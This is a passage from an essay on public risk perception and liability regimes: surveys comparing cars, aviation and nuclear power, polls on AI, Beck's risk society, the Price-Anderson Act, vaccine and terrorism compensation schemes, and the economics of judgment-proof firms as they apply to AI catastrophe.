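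A hazard that scored high on one of the nine scales often scored high on several others. Fischhoff and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions in many overlapping measures, to reduce the nine scales to two. In later studies, the two dimensions were "dread", which combines gut fear, lack of control, and catastrophic and fatal effects, and "unknown", which covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Slovic later reported that people wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored high on dread.

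In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The participants ranked the risks in much the same order as the Oregon sample had 35 years earlier. Their average ratings of four technologies are relevant to the puzzle of cars and reactors.

| Rating | Motor vehicles | Railways | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
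|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Common (1) or dreaded (7) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Voluntary (1) or involuntary (7) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| New (1) or old (7) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Perceived benefit | 60 | 61 | 51 | 58 |
| Perceived risk | 50 | 35 | 34 | 64 |
| Times safer it would have to be (risk group / benefit group) | 7.9 / 4.7 | 0.9 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 2.5 / 2.7 |

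Participants gave airliners and reactors the same score for killing many people at once, and similar scores for benefit. Yet they thought flying could acceptably be a little riskier than it was, while they wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer. They saw the reactor's risk as newer and much less voluntary. They rated cars as closer to killing people one at a time than airliners or reactors, and wanted them five to eight times safer. The exact figure for cars deserves little weight, since some of the answers are odd. The same people wanted skiing at least seven times safer and were content with handguns, the item they rated most dangerous. Still, their answer on cars hardly shows that they were content with the death toll.

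Fox-Glassman and Weber also fitted a model that predicted perceived risk from all nine scales. New or involuntary hazards scored higher, but whether a hazard killed people singly or in large numbers made no significant difference once the other scales were in the model. This is weaker evidence against the importance of diffuseness than it looks, because the model had only 30 items, and those that could kill many people at once also tended to be dreaded (a correlation of 0.68) and hard to control. Large accidents may frighten people by making a technology seem uncontrollable, and this kind of model cannot separate the two effects.

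In 2013, perceived benefit was no longer linked to acceptable risk. It was linked to involuntariness, with each extra point on the involuntary scale predicting 15.6 more points of benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that society is more likely to impose a risky technology on people when its benefits are large. Electric power had the highest perceived benefit and an above-average score for involuntariness. Wide use of such a technology may reflect people's inability to refuse it rather than their consent.

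Acceptance grew over the period. The share of judgements that an activity should be safer fell from 50 to 26 per cent. Part of the change may come from the different samples, but Fox-Glassman and Weber think many of the activities had become more familiar and, partly through regulation, safer. Dread of commercial aviation fell more than dread of any other form of transport, while its accidents declined and its passenger numbers grew. Nuclear power, once an outlier on the "unknown" dimension, now ranked only tenth of the 30, though participants still rated its risk near the top.

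### What polls on AI measure

Neither survey asked about AI. Going by the wording of the scales, advanced AI would probably score as new, poorly understood and hard for an exposed person to control, nearer to the reactor than to the car. The comparison with nuclear power fails in one respect, because the public has usually feared nuclear accidents more than experts do, while *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) found the two groups close together on AI.

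Mandel relied on a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which 912 college graduates put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Skilled generalist forecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The experts disagreed widely, and Mandel could not explain why the public's estimate was close to theirs. Still, the figures make it hard to dismiss public alarm as ignorance of what specialists think.

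By 2026, public alarm about AI had spread well beyond the risk of extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted on 24–28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities in both parties were worried, at 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

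CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, describes a public that wants to slow AI development but not stop it. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances. These answers do not establish public support for a ban or for leaving AI companies as free as they are now.

Polls about the worst outcomes of AI give very different results. The magazine New Humanist reports that when the polling firm YouGov asked Britons to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction, 7 per cent included AI in 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023. In 2024 YouGov found that 39 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. Someone who thinks AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction could reasonably be concerned about it and still leave it out of their top three, because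 nuclear war, pandemics and climate change seem more likely. But YouGov polled different people in different years and countries, so the wording of the questions explains only part of the gap.

Answers can also change within an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard book talk estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe if nothing impeded the development of advanced AI. The median rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. People who choose to attend such a talk do not represent the public, and the condition that nothing impedes development encourages high estimates. The result mainly shows that many people's estimates are unsettled.

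Poll results may also depend on what the pollster calls the technology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) draws on a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023, with questions that referred variously to "robots/AIs", "LLMs" (the large language models behind chatbots) and "chatbots". A respondent who pictures a homework helper is considering a different risk from one who pictures an autonomous machine. Questions about legislation have a similar weakness. New Humanist reports that four in five Americans supported a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, but few people outside the state can have known its terms, so many must have relied on the pollster's description.

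The AP-NORC survey also asked how important various government priorities were. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China. The order is informative, but because respondents could call everything important, the figures don't show how much innovation they would give up for control.

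Fear of losing jobs complicates the idea that the public worries mainly about a single catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that losing jobs, including his own, was his main concern. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock. Job losses of this kind would kill nobody, but they might not be diffuse either, since one technology could put a whole trade out of work within a few years. Invasions of privacy are a better example of diffuse harm because they happen in separate events, and people object to those too. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) cites surveys in which Americans and Europeans worried about privacy, jobs and weaker human oversight while granting that AI could improve health care and transport. It also notes that averages can hide groups with different fears. The 64 per cent who want a slower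 pace may include both people who have never thought about extinction and people who are preoccupied with it.

### Using AI without approving of it

More than a billion people use AI. By Starr's reasoning, their use of it would show that they accept its risks, but the polls suggest that many of them do not.

The two facts are easier to reconcile if willingness to use a technology and trust in it are separate attitudes. A student can rely on a chatbot for an essay and still doubt that AI will be good for most people. *From tools to thieves* (2025) measured the two attitudes separately. It measured trust by asking people how far they agreed that AI would be accurate, that it would be "safe and secure to use", and that it would "have a positive effect on most people". It measured willingness by asking whether they would rely on AI's information, depend on its decisions, or share personal data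 and feelings with it.

Giving up the chatbot would also do almost nothing to reduce the risks she fears. She would lose its help, and the companies would go on building more powerful systems at the same speed. Theusch will face the driverless trucks whether or not he ever opens an AI app. Using AI is largely voluntary, but exposure to its wider effects mostly isn't, and the 2013 ratings suggest that involuntary risks worry people more. Whether using AI amounts to consent in a moral sense is a separate question.

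AI's potential benefits may help explain why alarm about it has led to so little protest. New Humanist observed in late 2025 that fear of superintelligence had produced only a few small demonstrations, unlike fear of nuclear war or climate change. It suggested that people find it hard to rally against a machine that might cure a relative's cancer. This explanation is plausible but untested, and habit or a sense of helplessness could also explain the lack of protest.

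Trust in the people who might control the risk is low. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 67 per cent disapproved. Thirty-nine per cent trusted neither party to do a good job, a larger share than chose either party. These figures concern politicians, not AI companies, though some respondents connect the two. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government's approach was to "allow these companies to do whatever they want", which is a fair description of innovator autonomy.

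As with the burst dams, diffuseness probably explains why people overlook a harm better than why they accept one. When researchers ask, people say that cars should be much safer. Choice and familiarity seem to matter more than diffuseness to what people will accept on reflection, as the gap between airliners and reactors suggests. The evidence on whether benefits make a risk more acceptable is mixed, and the surveys of 1978 and 2013 did not measure trust in the people who run the technologies.

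The public accepts airliners, which can kill hundreds of people at a time, though their makers never had the freedom that AI companies have. Official approval before sale may be part of the reason, but it cannot be enough by itself, because nuclear reactors need licences too and the public accepts them less readily. Most Americans already want AI to slow down, though it has not yet caused a disaster like the Johnstown flood. If choice and control matter as much as these surveys suggest, the public could stop tolerating the AI industry even if its accidents stayed as scattered as car crashes.

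## Bounded harm and the industries that outgrew it

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck's theory of risk suggests why people might accept airliners more readily than reactors, although either can kill many people at once. An airliner crashes in one place on one day, and insurers pay the families of the dead. A reactor accident can harm people in other countries and people not yet born, and no insurer has promised to pay for all of it. Beck set out the theory in *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the year a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine.

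### Beck's calculus of risk

Industry always injured people, but in Beck's account the industrial countries learned to live with the injuries through what he called the calculus of risk. Many separate accidents add up to a fairly steady total, so insurers could charge premiums that compensated victims whether or not anyone was at fault. People could then accept a new factory without first agreeing who would be to blame for its accidents. Beck likened this combination of calculation, insurance and compensation to a social contract. Workers' compensation is the clearest example.

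In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) attributes the contract's survival to compensation. Accidents could happen, he says, "as long as and because they were considered compensatible". This is nearly the first step of the argument about AI, but Beck offered it as an interpretation, and the history of tort law counts against it. Injured brakemen and survivors of the Johnstown flood mostly got no compensation from the people who had harmed them. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, reports that the most common criticism of Beck's theory is that he makes sweeping assumptions about what the public thinks without consulting data.

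Beck argued that nuclear, chemical and genetic technologies void the contract, and by 2006 he had added climate change, financial crises and terrorism to the list.

The new hazards are "de-localised". Their harm is not bounded, because it crosses national borders and may take decades to appear, as with nuclear waste. The chain of causes can also be so long that nobody can reliably say who did what, so a court may be unable to identify a defendant. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his 1986 book, Beck wrote that nuclear accidents outlast generations and injure people born years later and far away.

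They are also incalculable, because the knowledge needed to estimate the damage does not exist yet. Beck's example is CFCs, a family of refrigerator coolants. About forty-five years passed between their discovery and 1974, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Studying every refrigerator accident of the 1930s would not have helped an insurer estimate that damage.

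Finally, money cannot compensate for these harms. Beck said that if the climate has changed irreversibly, or terrorists already have weapons of mass destruction, "then it is too late". Following the French theorist François Ewald, he concluded that the precautionary principle must then replace compensation.

Beck expected the old institutions to go on working, but in a way that hid their failure. He called this organised irresponsibility. Jerónimo's encyclopedia entry *Risk Society* illustrates the idea with pollution, where environmental laws multiply as the damage grows, yet no institution seems responsible for it.

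### What insurers covered after all

In a 1986 chapter, Beck wrote that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". Taken literally, this was wrong about the United States, where private insurers had covered reactors since 1957, though never for the worst case. Mythen's criticism applies here: he thinks Beck treats catastrophe as the model for all risk and does not separate calculable risks from hypothetical ones. A burst pipe that closes a plant for a month and a meltdown upwind of a city are both nuclear accidents, but an insurer can price only the first.

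The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave Beck's critics a stronger case. *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, a study of how American insurers and officials responded, finds that the insurance system compensated the losses reasonably well. Insurers and the government then reorganised the market so that terrorism cover stayed on sale in many places, with the government as the ultimate manager of the risk. According to the study, this challenges many of Beck's claims, though the system is fragile.

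In his reply, Beck partly conceded the point. *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen 2009) quotes him as writing in 2002 that private insurers would not vanish from such markets, and that the open question was how businesses, insurance companies and states would divide the costs. By 2008, in *World at Risk*, he claimed only that the traditional methods of risk assessment and insurance were "no longer fully functional". *Ulrich Beck* (Sørensen 2018) still places risks that nobody can calculate or insure at the centre of the theory.

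The weaker claim is easier to defend. If private firms cannot cover worst-case losses alone, somebody has to decide who will cover the rest. American legislators have made that decision several times since the 1950s.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, under federal licences. In March 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated what a serious reactor accident might do. In its worst case, a reactor thirty miles from a large city would release half its radioactive products, killing 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing $7 billion in property damage. The experts Brookhaven consulted thought a major release very unlikely, but their estimates ran from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. An insurance premium based on the highest estimate would be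 10,000 times as large as one based on the lowest.

Private insurers combined to offer $60 million of cover for each plant. This was a very large sum for a single risk at the time, but less than one per cent of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Reactor makers and utilities told Congress that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed that September, added $500 million of public money to the insurers' $60 million. The total of $560 million, less than a twelfth of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case, became a liability cap, a legal limit on what an industry must pay for an accident.

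Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years, while insurers gathered experience. It has kept renewing the Act, and the 2024 renewal runs until the end of 2065. The main change came in 1975, when Congress began to replace the public money with a pool that every reactor operator pays into after an accident at any plant. The government's $500 million layer was gone by 1982.

The Price-Anderson Act now requires the operator of a large nuclear plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme owe up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. The two layers cap the industry's liability at a little over $16 billion. If an accident causes $10 billion of harm, the plant's insurers pay $500 million and the reactor owners pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor,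 which they can spread over five years. If the harm is $50 billion, no company owes the roughly $34 billion above the cap. The Act commits Congress to consider what further action is needed to compensate the public, but it sets aside no money and specifies no amount.

Injured people keep their right to sue, and a federal court hears all the claims from one accident. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", defendants become strictly liable. The commission declined to do so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left their homes.

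Japan, by contrast, made nuclear operators strictly liable without a ceiling and required 120 billion yen of cover for a site like Fukushima. After the 2011 accident, the government had to create a public body to advance money to the operator, TEPCO. In 2023 officials put the cost of compensation alone at 9.2 trillion yen (more than $60 billion), about 77 times the required cover and nearly four times the American pool. TEPCO could not pay most of what it owed, so the Japanese public stood behind the industry as the American public does. The legal difference still matters because TEPCO continues to owe the money, which an American operator would not.

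### The Supreme Court's reasoning in Duke Power

People living near two planned reactor sites in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, together with an environmental group and a trade union. In 1977 the trial judge ruled in their favor, holding that the Act encouraged carelessness, put the cost of an accident on the people injured, and gave them nothing adequate in return for the damages they might lose.

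In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) the Supreme Court reversed him, with no justice dissenting. Chief Justice Warren Burger called the cap "a classic example of an economic regulation", so the challengers had to show that Congress had acted arbitrarily, and he thought they had not. Congress wanted private firms to build reactors, the firms had said they would not without a cap, and an accident costing more than $560 million seemed extremely unlikely.

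Burger also denied that the cap would make operators careless. He argued that they could not build or run a plant without satisfying the federal regulator, and that an operator that wrecked its own reactor would lose a great deal of money whatever it owed the neighbours. The accident at Three Mile Island a year later supported his second point, since the cleanup cost the reactor's owners about a billion dollars. But neither the risk of such a loss nor licensing had prevented the accident.

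Sixty years earlier the justices had doubted whether a state could abolish an injured worker's right to sue without an adequate substitute. Burger left open whether the constitution requires a substitute, because he thought neighbours of a reactor had one. They got an assured fund, less to prove and a promise of further action from Congress. They gave up a claim for full damages against a company "whose resources might well be exhausted at an early stage". If the company could never have paid, a cap takes less from accident victims than it appears to. But this comparison assumes that the reactor will exist either way, and the trial judge had found that the plants would probably not be built without the Act. If so, without the Act the neighbours would have faced no risk from those plants.

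### Vaccines

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and President Gerald Ford proposed to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. Vaccine injuries are usually scattered, but here tens of millions of people would receive the same new product within a few months, so one undetected defect could reach all of them.

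Congress hesitated until August, when an unexplained pneumonia killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. The disease was not swine flu, but legislators passed the bill within days. The law required anyone injured by the vaccine to claim against the United States instead of the manufacturer, and it let the government recover its costs from negligent manufacturers. The programme vaccinated more than 40 million people before officials stopped it in December, because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The expected pandemic did not occur. Some 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out roughly $90 million.

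Ten years later, parents blamed a long-established childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage, and their lawsuits drove two of the three American manufacturers out of the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents. Parents apply to a special federal tribunal and need not prove fault. For injuries on an official list, they need not prove causation either if symptoms appeared within a set time. The Act limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. A family that rejects the award may still sue the manufacturer, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that it cannot argue that the vaccine should have had a safer design.

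The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. It comes closer than any other scheme here to the bargain in workers' compensation, because people give up most of their right to sue in return for quicker and surer payment. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines got more protection and gave less in return. A 2005 public health emergency statute bars nearly all suits against them except for wilful misconduct, and sends the injured to a separate federal fund. By 2025 that fund had paid a few dozen of the more than 13,000 people who had filed claims over COVID-19 products.

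### Rockets

Commercial launch companies have needed a federal licence since 1984. In 1988 Congress added a three-layer system for covering harm to the public. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss that a launch could plausibly cause, leaving out accidents less likely than about one in ten million, and the company must buy insurance for that amount, up to a limit of $500 million. The government offers to pay claims above the insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars, if Congress approves the money. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

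A person whose house a falling rocket destroys can sue in the ordinary way, but the launch company, its customers and their contractors must waive claims against one another. Under a 1972 treaty, the United States, like other launching states, is absolutely liable to other countries for damage its space objects do on the ground. The FAA will not license a flight that exposes any individual member of the public to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury. The government has never had to pay under the 1988 scheme.

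### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism free of charge as a routine part of commercial policies. The attacks cost them about $40 billion. Fifteen days later they told Congress that they would pay those claims but could not insure the next attack. Their argument, which was close to Beck's, was that nobody could say where or how often terrorists would strike, or what the attacks would cost.

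Bougen followed the congressional debates from 2001 to 2007 and found that this argument weakened almost at once. The aviation director at New Orleans airport testified that in the year before the attacks the airport had paid $321,000 for $300 million of cover that included war and terrorism. After 20 September insurers would not sell it any terrorism cover. Soon one insurer offered $50 million of cover for $450,000, and another offered the same for about $300,000. By late October the airport had an offer of $100 million for $573,000. The price per million dollars of cover had fallen from $9,000 to about $6,000 in a few weeks, with no federal help.

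In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a public backstop, a government promise to pay losses beyond what private parties or insurers cover. Insurers had to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the Treasury would refund most of an insurer's losses above a deductible. The Act capped combined payments by insurers and the Treasury at $100 billion a year and was to expire after three years. Congress has extended it four times, most recently through 2027, and the Treasury has not yet paid a claim.

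By 2004 an industry advisory body had sorted American cities into three classes of risk. Its rates for insuring a $10 million building and $5 million of contents against terrorism were $300 in most of the country, $6,200 in five cities including Boston and Los Angeles, and $50,000 in New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. These prices show that insurers were willing to sell, though one industry witness admitted that much of the work was guesswork. Most policies excluded chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and in 2006 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the market was highly unlikely to expand cover for such attacks by itself.

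Bougen attributes the Act's survival mainly to lobbying by insurers and property owners and to the politics of the war on terror, and much of the record supports him. The Treasury advised against renewal in 2005, arguing that the subsidy was crowding out private cover. But Beck was right about the extreme cases, since private firms would not insure a city against a nuclear bomb, even though they could insure an office tower against a truck bomb.

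The law required little of those it protected. The Congressional Budget Office observed that the subsidy gave owners of exposed buildings less incentive to reduce the damage an attack would do, because they paid less than the full price of the risk. A separate law, passed eleven days after the September 11 attacks, limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already held and created a public fund for the victims. Families who accepted money from the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines, and 97 per cent of the families of the dead accepted. The fund paid about $7 billion in total.

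### Did innovation follow the waivers?

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, generalizes from cases like these in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he argues that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims. He names several and comments on each with the single word "Waiver", though the arrangements are quite different.

| Ball's example | What limits the claims | What an injured outsider can still do |
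|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | The 2005 statute gives makers near-complete immunity | Apply to a federal fund, or prove wilful misconduct |
| Rocket launches | Participants waive claims against one another, and the state offers to share very large losses | Sue the launch company |
| Mobile phone masts | A 1996 statute stops local authorities from refusing a mast over radio emissions that meet federal limits | Sue if the mast falls; suits over lawful emissions face federal rules |
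| Websites and social media | Section 230, another 1996 provision, stops courts from treating a site as the publisher of what its users post | Sue the user who posted it |
| Software | No statute; customers sign away claims, and courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss | Sue, usually with difficulty |

Websites fit Ball's claim best. A person defamed on a social network usually has no claim against the company that carried the post, and Congress created no compensation fund as a substitute. This resembles Judge Earl's version of the exchange, in which the only compensation was a share of the general good. Software also fits fairly well, although Ball sees cracks in what he calls its liability wall. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a fatal car crash involving a filter that displayed a phone's speed.

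Ball's list does not show that limited liability caused the innovation, because it contains only successes. Nuclear power has had a liability cap for longer than any of them, yet American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978 and then ordered none for decades. The car industry, by contrast, had its fastest growth after New York's highest court ruled in 1916 that a driver could sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers in 1993 and found that those with moderate liability costs did more research and development, while those with very high costs did less. Moderate liability gives firms a reason to invent safer products, but liability that could ruin them gives them a reason to leave the market, as the makers of the childhood vaccine did.

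Ball also overlooks that Congress required federal licences for reactors, vaccines and rocket launches before it limited liability for any of them. Those industries never had full innovator autonomy, so they offer little evidence of whether the public would accept it without redress. Websites and software had both autonomy and liability protection, but the harm they did was mostly financial or reputational and could not have destroyed a city.

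So redress was not always part of the bargain, but the exceptions follow a pattern. When the worst case was large, the state usually required prior authorisation and arranged for someone other than the company to pay. It let companies launch freely and escape most claims only when the worst case looked small. Ball seems to accept something like this division. He would let AI companies and their customers settle most liability by contract, but says this would not suit a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic, for which he mentions the nuclear industry's pool as a possible model. One reader of his essay pointed out that contracts also don't protect bystanders, who never signed them.

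### The payer of last resort

The Price-Anderson Act, the vaccine funds, the launch scheme and the terrorism programme differ in who pays first, but all of them ultimately rely on a government that survives the disaster and can tax and borrow. Lawmakers reasonably took this for granted. Brookhaven's $7 billion damage estimate was less than two per cent of American national income in 1957. Even a terrorist attack that exhausted the insurance programme's $100 billion would leave the Treasury able to pay.

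The Chernobyl accident tested the assumption harder than any American accident has. Its fallout reached much of Europe, but the Soviet Union paid nothing to other countries, and West Germany compensated its own farmers. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, its promises to evacuees and clean-up workers passed to governments that had neither built the reactor nor run it. Belarus, where most of the fallout had landed, spent about 22 per cent of its national budget on the consequences that year. It could do so only because most of the country was still habitable and its people still worked and paid taxes.

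## Harm that cannot be compensated or reversed

A government that can tax and borrow can pay the damages that a bankrupt reactor owner owes. But even when someone can pay, compensation fails if money cannot make up for the loss, if the victims cannot prove who caused it, or if no claimant or court is left. Each failure also weakens deterrence, because a firm that doesn't expect to pay for a harm has less reason to prevent it.

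### What the law pays for a death

In 1808 an English court heard a claim from a man named Baker, who had been riding with his wife on top of a stagecoach when it overturned. He was bruised, and she died about a month later. Lord Ellenborough told the jury that a civil court could not treat the death of a human being as an injury, a rule under which defendants often owed less for killing a passenger than for crippling one. Baker could recover for his bruises and for the loss of his wife's company until she died, and the jury gave him £100.

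Parliament let bereaved families sue in 1846, and American states soon passed similar statutes. Most of these statutes still measure the award by what the survivors lost, chiefly the money the dead person would have brought home. The estate can usually also claim for pain suffered before death. But American law generally gives no damages for death itself, as the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case*, so someone who instantly kills a person without a family may owe nothing. A few states, including Connecticut and New Mexico, let the estate recover for the lost enjoyment of life.

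Federal safety regulators base the value of a life on what people want in return for a small extra chance of dying. If 10,000 workers each want another $1,300 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of a fatal accident, together they want $13 million for the one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million. By contrast, the September 11 fund, which started from lost earnings and added set sums for suffering, paid the families of the dead about $2 million on average.

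Suppose a $300 device would remove a one-in-10,000 chance that a machine kills someone. The device is worth $1,300 by the regulators' measure. If a death costs the manufacturer $2 million in damages, the device saves it only $200 on average, so a manufacturer that considers only its legal bill will not install it. The saving is even smaller if the likely victim is a pensioner with no dependants.

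The low award can be defended because the money goes to the survivors, and $13 million would often be far more than they had lost. Firms also have reasons besides damages to prevent deaths, since they face regulators, prosecutors and nervous customers. But when damages are based on survivors' losses, an accident that kills whole families leaves fewer people to claim for each death, and one that killed everyone would result in no damages.

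### The firm that cannot pay

Larger awards would not help against a defendant who cannot pay the existing ones. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models an injurer who chooses how much care to take. An injurer who can pay in full minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If his assets, y, are smaller than h, he minimises x + p(x)y instead, because he can never pay more than y.

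Suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets has a new product with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. The expected harm is $5 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is 0.1 per cent of $50 billion, or $50 million, which is 1 per cent of the expected harm. If it cares only about money, it will stop spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected liability by only a dollar, even though that dollar would still prevent about $100 of expected harm. Even a firm with $1 trillion in assets would be liable for only a fifth of the expected harm.

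Suppose an extra round of testing would halve the risk. The testing would be worth $2.5 billion to the public but only $25 million to the firm under strict liability, so the firm would not spend $30 million on it. Under negligence it would, provided courts treated the testing as part of reasonable care, because a careful firm owes no damages and would save the full $50 million it otherwise expected to pay. If the testing cost $200 million, the firm would not do it under either rule, although the public benefit would be more than twelve times the cost.

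The firm has little reason to insure voluntarily either, since 99 per cent of a fair premium for the full $5 trillion would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. In Shavell's model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk never buys such cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if his assets exceed a certain level.

The calculation already includes the firm's existence, because $50 billion is all it has to lose. It therefore accounts for the argument, which Chief Justice Burger made about reactor owners, that no sensible company gambles with its own existence. If the accident itself would wipe out that sum, the prospect of a lawsuit adds no further deterrent. Conscience or fear for their own lives may also restrain the firm's managers, but Shavell's model leaves out these motives.

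Shavell found a drawback in every remedy he considered. Compulsory insurance adds a second payer but can create moral hazard. A minimum asset requirement excludes people who could afford the expected harm but not the worst case, such as a chemical plant owner with expected losses of $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Few if any companies would qualify if the possible loss were $5 trillion. Courts can also pursue a firm's shareholders, which might have helped the survivors at Johnstown, but even wealthy shareholders are unlikely to have $5 trillion between them. Safety regulation directly requires firms to take precautions, but it is limited by what the regulator knows and does not make them pay for the remaining risk. The threat of prison can influence people who have no money to lose, but imprisonment is expensive for society.

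### When the cause or the court is missing

A firm with plenty of money can still escape liability if nobody can connect it to the harm. Economists call such a firm a "disappearing defendant". Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, observe that earlier writers used this term interchangeably with "judgment-proof", and propose to separate the two. The distinction matters because charging a multiple of the harm can restore the incentives of a rich firm that often escapes proof, such as one that dumps toxic waste at night, but achieves nothing against a bankrupt firm. The two problems also compound each other. If the chance of proving its responsibility is one in five, the $50 billion firm's expected liability falls from $50 million to $10 million, or 0.2 per cent of the expected harm.

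Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If pollution raises the number of cases of a certain cancer in a town from 100 to 140, each patient can show only a 29 per cent chance that the pollution was responsible, so all 140 lose and the polluter pays nothing for the 40 extra cancers. If the pollution had raised the number to 210, each patient could show a 52 per cent chance and all of them might win.

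Several companies may also contribute to the same harm from AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which one American company publishes a model and Chinese laboratories learn enough from it to narrow the gap with the leading companies. A second American company then hurries, takes less care and releases a system that causes harm. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold the first company liable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI laboratories disclose little about their testing and safety measures, which makes it hard to establish who is liable after something goes wrong.

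Weil also considers harm so disruptive that the legal system stops working. Chernobyl is a partial example, since the state that ran the reactor later dissolved, though the victims and their new governments survived. After a coup, the victims and the courts may remain, but the judges answer to the people who did the harm. Human extinction would leave no claimant, defendant or judge. If no court will be able to give judgment, even a rich defendant can expect to pay nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for near misses, while courts still work.

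### The value of waiting

If a firm had to compensate people fully, it would count the whole loss before acting, so it would have the right incentives even when the harm was irreversible. But irreversibility also affects when to act. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry in France, studied irreversible decisions, such as cutting down an old forest. They showed that if better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value, that the average outcome leaves out.

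Suppose a project has a 0.9 probability of being safe and gaining 10, and a 0.1 probability of being dangerous and losing 50. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or +4, so the project looks worthwhile. Now suppose that waiting a few years would reduce the gain to 9 but reveal whether the project is dangerous, and that nobody would go ahead if it were.

| Choice | Outcome if safe (0.9) | Outcome if dangerous (0.1) | Average |
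|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now, loss irreversible | +10 | −50 | +4.0 |
| Wait, then decide | +9 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Go ahead now, loss stoppable | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

Waiting is worth 4.1 more than going ahead, even though the average outcome of going ahead is positive. Going ahead becomes the better choice if people can notice the trouble and stop the loss at 5, because they then learn about the danger from a small loss and keep the larger gain. Thierer's argument for learning by trial and error is correct in such cases, and with these numbers it holds as long as people can stop the loss before it reaches 9.

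The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. Some dangers show up only in use, and if the delay reveals nothing, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50, or 3.1, which is less than going ahead at once. But in this example, waiting is better if it has more than an 18 per cent chance of exposing a danger that exists.

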